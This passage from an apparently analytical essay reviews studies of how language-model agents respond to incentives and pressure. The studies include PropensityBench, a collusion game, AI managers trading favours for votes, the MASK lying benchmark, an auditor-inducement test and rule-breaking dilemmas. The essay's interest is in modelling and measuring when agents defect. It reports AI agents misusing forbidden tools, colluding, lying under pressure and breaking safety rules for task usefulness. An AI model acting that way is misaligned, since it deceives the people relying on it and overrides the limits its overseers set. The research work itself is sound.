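| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 91 | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 6.4 | 84.3% |

No single multiplier for pressure would fit these models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had similar misuse rates without pressure, 3.7% and 3.6%, but under pressure the rates rose to 77.8% and 12.2%. Applying the other models' average multiplier to Gemini 2.0 Flash would have badly underestimated its misuse.

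For some models, renaming the tool had a larger effect than pressure. With o4-mini, all the pressure messages together raised misuse from 7.8% to 15.8%, and giving the tool a harmless name raised it further to 59.3%, although the warnings about the tool's effects stayed the same. A formula with only gains, penalties and detection rates would not account for this increase. Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain it either, since the models said in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool.

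Average misuse varied little with the kind of pressure, from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial losses. An agent that cared mainly about getting caught should have responded most to the loss of oversight, but misuse in that case was 48.2%, close to the 46.4% for deadlines. Part of this similarity comes from the design, because all six averages include misuse from before any pressure message arrived. Each message also changed the sender and five aspects of the situation at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one payoff.

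### Curves that can only rise

Sehwag and colleagues contrast Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose misuse occurred mostly at early levels, with GPT-4o, whose misuse rose more steadily. By level 4, Gemini had reached 97% of its final total and GPT-4o had reached 47%. These totals are cumulative and each run ends at the first misuse, so the curve cannot fall, however the pressure changes.

A more useful figure is the share of runs still in progress at each level that fail there. It can be estimated from each model's final misuse rate and the published share of its failures at each level.

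| Pressure level | Gemini 2.5 Pro: total so far | Gemini 2.5 Pro: remaining runs that fail here | GPT-4o: total so far | GPT-4o: remaining runs that fail here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 58% | 34% | 14% | 11% |
| 2 | 69% | 26% | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 74% | 16% | 18% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 10% | 22% | 5% |
| 6 | 78% | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| 8 | 78% | 0.4% | 36% | 4% |
| 12 | 79% | 0.4% | 46% | 4% |

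GPT-4o's misuse rate per level jumps at the first pressure message and then stays between 2% and 6%, with no clear upward trend. The steady climb in its cumulative misuse is therefore mostly what we would expect from repeated chances to fail. A model with a fixed 5% chance of misuse at each of the 13 levels, including level 0, would misuse the tool in 49% of runs, even if the pressure had no effect.

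Gemini gives way at a lower rate as the pressure rises. The scenarios in which it gives way easily drop out first, leaving those in which it was always likely to refuse. Having refused several times in the same conversation may also make it more likely to refuse again. The falling rate therefore doesn't show that harsher messages make the model behave better.

The totals also can't show whether a model switches sharply within a single scenario. Suppose one model has an exact threshold in each scenario, somewhere between levels 1 and 12, while another has the same small chance of failing at every level. For both models, the log of a failed run would show some number of compliant levels followed by one misuse. To tell them apart, a tester could run a single scenario many times, starting directly at level 5 with no earlier messages. The first model would fail either every time or never, and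 the second would fail occasionally.

Over 90% of GPT-4o's misuses of the tool came immediately after a pressure message, but this timing doesn't show that the messages caused them. GPT-4o also gave up on the task at about half of the levels, and giving up triggered the next message at once, so many of its chances to misuse the tool came right after a message anyway.

### Scaling every payoff by the same number

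Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by 10 should not change what an exact maximiser does, because the best action stays the same. Under logit choice, it has the same effect as multiplying the payoff sensitivity by 10. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large playing ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in English and Vietnamese.

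The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. If both players cooperated, each got 2, and if both defected, each got 6. If only one defected, that player got 0 and the other got 10. In any single round, defecting therefore reduced a player's penalty by 2 if the other cooperated and by 4 if the other defected. The researchers then multiplied every penalty by 0.1 or 10.

A logit player with a sensitivity of 1 defects 55% of the time at the smallest payoff scale, 88% at the ordinary scale and practically always at the largest, if it considers only the current round and expects the other player to cooperate. Mistral also defected more as the penalties grew, whereas GPT-4o became more selfish as they shrank and Claude showed no consistent pattern. Huynh and colleagues also report that defection was generally highest when the penalties were smallest, which is hard to reconcile with their description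 of Mistral.

These results count against exact maximising for GPT-4o and Mistral, but they don't rule out logit choice. A player who expects cooperation to bring higher payoffs in later rounds may expect to lose overall by defecting now. Under logit choice, larger stakes then make that player less likely to defect, as happened with GPT-4o. Logit choice can fit both models' patterns if the modeller is free to choose the weight each model gives to later rounds, so the experiment is a weak test of it.

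Some of the changes may have been mistakes. For example, Claude seems to have tried to maximize its penalties at the smallest scale in Vietnamese. Models also often changed direction between English and Vietnamese. Three scales are too few to distinguish a step from a curve, and multiplying all the penalties by the same positive number never changes the sign of the gain from defection.

### When payoffs matter only in borderline cases

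Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, varied the payoffs in a game where eight agents decided whether to collude. If enough agents colluded, everyone's capital grew, but if too few did, the colluders lost money and the others kept what they had. The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, or of two versions of it trained to avoid collusion.

Han and colleagues varied the number of colluders needed, t (2, 4, 6 or 8), and the ratio k of the gain from successful collusion to the loss from a failed attempt (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4). The number needed mattered most, and the ratio made a clear difference mainly in borderline cases. For example, when six colluders were needed, collusion increased in the untrained model only at the highest ratio. The researchers conclude that the size of the reward mattered less than how likely success seemed.

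An exact maximiser would behave in much the same way. An agent's choice helps it only if exactly t − 1 others join, and hurts it only if fewer than that do. Joining therefore has a positive expected gain when

k > P(fewer than t − 1 others join) / P(exactly t − 1 others join)

Suppose each agent thinks that every other agent will join with probability 0.6, independently of the rest.

| Colluders needed | Ratio k must exceed | Tested ratios that are high enough |
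| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.095 | All five |
| 4 | 0.497 | 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 8 | 35 | None |

At 2 and 8, none of the tested ratios would change the agent's choice. At 6, only the highest one would, as in the experiment. The probability of 0.6 is an assumption, and other values would move the borderline. But an agent that calculates exactly can still show no visible response to a reward in most cases, because it responds only when the reward takes it across a threshold. A researcher who averaged over all 20 combinations might wrongly report that the model is insensitive to payoffs.

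A steep logit curve would give a similar table, and the tested ratios, which double each time, are too coarse to distinguish it from a threshold. The agents also saw one another's choices over three rounds. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, although the payoffs stayed the same. Their expectations about each other had changed, and so had their thresholds for k. The sample instructions describe the choice as investing in a shared pool, so an agent that colluded may not have seen it as breaking a rule.

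### Paying the manager

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put groups of five AI agents in a game where each could contribute tokens to a common pool. The agents elected one member of the group as manager, who could reward or punish the others. The job paid 5 tokens per round, paid nothing, or cost 3 tokens. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

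Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, such as favours in return for votes. With a salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did too. Qwen's rate more than doubled, from 12 to 26 deals per 100 decisions, while Claude's rose only from 20 to 23.8. GPT-4o never offered any. Seyedin and colleagues say that it matters whether the job pays or costs, but not how much, citing a further test in which the job cost 5 tokens.

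This is roughly what a threshold at zero would look like. But raising the cost from 3 to 5 tests only the unprofitable side, where an agent has little reason to want the job. Trying salaries of 1, 2 and 3 would better show whether deal-making starts abruptly.

Grok contributed in 16% of cases on its own and in every case with a manager, but the threat of punishment may account for only a small part of this increase. The groups with managers could also talk to each other, and in a separate experiment without managers, communication alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%.

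### Lying and the value of honesty

Another approach is to compare models with different preferences. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 language models on about 1,500 prompts that pressured them to lie. They asked each model the same factual question neutrally and under pressure, and counted a lie when the model contradicted its neutral answer. Among ten leading models of the time, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

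The researchers also estimated how much each model valued honesty. They asked about its preferences among many outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report, and converted the answers into utilities. Models that put a higher utility on honest outcomes relative to dishonest ones tended to lie less, with a correlation of −0.52 in one version of the analysis. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that a model lies when its other goals outweigh the value it puts on honesty.

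The correlation is consistent with the incentive model, in which a higher moral cost makes defection less attractive. It can't show how lying changes with the payoff, because each AI model contributes only one data point and nobody varied what a given model could gain by lying. Training might also produce both honest behaviour and a stated preference for honesty, without the preference causing the behaviour.

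### Tests of newer models

All the models in PropensityBench date from 2024 or 2025. Among the studies that vary an incentive, *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested the most recent models: GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna; Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5; and the open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B. Some of them ran at more than one level of reasoning, for a total of 12 versions.

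Each model played an auditor who had to estimate an amount that a company should have recorded, such as its allowance for customers who won't pay. Someone then said that the estimate was too high or too low, but gave no reason. Under auditing standards, an auditor should disregard an unsupported objection from the client. In some versions the objection came with a hint of a reward, either a promotion from the auditor's boss or a job from the client's finance chief.

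The inducement made the models change their estimates less. Wang measured each change as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's expectation. Compared with a message containing an irrelevant remark of similar length, the inducement reduced movement in the requested direction by an average of 5.8 percentage points. It also made the models 41 points more likely to refer the matter to someone senior and 59 points more likely to mention a threat to their independence.

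The effect on the estimates is less certain than the effect on reporting. Both inducements praised the auditor, and praise alone also made the models stick to their estimates. Compared with praise alone, the inducement significantly reduced movement in the estimates in only four of the 12 versions. The inducement was also only a hint, and a language model has no career to advance, so it is unclear whether the hint offered the model anything of value.

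Even so, an offer can add to the agent's expected gain, and the agent may also take it as a sign that something improper is going on. In the toner experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, a stated fine made one model break a rule it had otherwise followed. In the audit experiment, a stated benefit made models more careful. An analyst who simply added the value of the promotion to the gain from yielding would have predicted the opposite.

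The audit experiment can't show whether the models' behavior changes gradually or switches suddenly as the payoff grows, because the inducement was either present or absent. A better version would offer sums such as $100, $1,000 and $10,000 for changing the estimate, with enough repeats to find any sum at which the models become much more likely to change it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, give an explicit formula for when a model breaks a rule. Let U be an action's usefulness for the task, and let K be a fixed penalty inside the agent that applies if the action's risk exceeds a safety limit. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

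U − K, if the action exceeds the limit

U, if it does not

The agent therefore breaks the rule whenever the best forbidden action is more useful than the best permitted one by more than K. The threshold is sharp, and K is a flat penalty like the one in Stigler's example.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, in dilemmas where staying useful conflicted with safety rules. Most misbehaved in over 65% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in over 98%. The experiment doesn't test the formula, because it didn't raise U in small steps while keeping the violation the same. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the dilemmas and simulated the consequences of each action, which might have affected its score.

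### Are AI failures strategic at all?

Models of strategic defection assume that an agent fails in a consistent direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI models fail this way or in ways that serve no goal. If failures that serve no goal are more common, a base error rate with multipliers may describe AI failures better than an incentive factor does.

They run a model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

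incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes are scattered around the right answer.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were often more coherent on easy tasks but sometimes less coherent on hard ones. When the researchers trained small networks to imitate a mathematical optimiser, larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance.

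They expect that future AI failures may often look like industrial accidents caused by unpredictable behaviour, and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This gives anyone estimating failure rates a reason to spend more effort assessing task length and difficulty, which already resemble performance shaping factors, and less assessing what the model might gain.

Incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.5. A rise in incoherence therefore does not by itself show that a model has become more erratic.

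Rare defections also count as incoherent under this measure. Suppose the right action is to comply, and an agent defects on a certain job with probability p. If complying counts as 0 and defecting as 1, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to p, so the incoherence is 1 − p. A logit agent that defects in 1% of runs has an incoherence of 0.99, even if that 1% is entirely a response to the payoff. An exact maximiser above its threshold always defects, so its incoherence is 0.

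The choice of tasks also matters. A model gains nothing by getting a science question wrong, so failures on such questions are mostly the equivalent of slips and mistakes. These failures are weak evidence of what the same model would do if breaking a rule were the only way to finish its task. In PropensityBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash's misuse rate rose from 3.7% to 77.8%, which is hard to attribute to random variation alone.

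The objection still has some merit. Many of the experimental results depend on details that would not enter a payoff calculation, such as the name of a tool or the language of the instructions. Those effects can be consistent from run to run, and would then count as bias, but one would not expect them from an agent that carefully weighs gains against losses. Claude also tried to increase its own penalties, which looks even less like a strategy.

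Repeated runs could help settle both questions if researchers also varied the payoff. For an exact maximiser, the variance across runs is zero at every gain except possibly the threshold. For a logit agent, it peaks at 0.25 at the threshold and falls on both sides, with a narrower peak when the sensitivity is higher. If failures are unrelated to incentives, the variance stays about the same at every gain.
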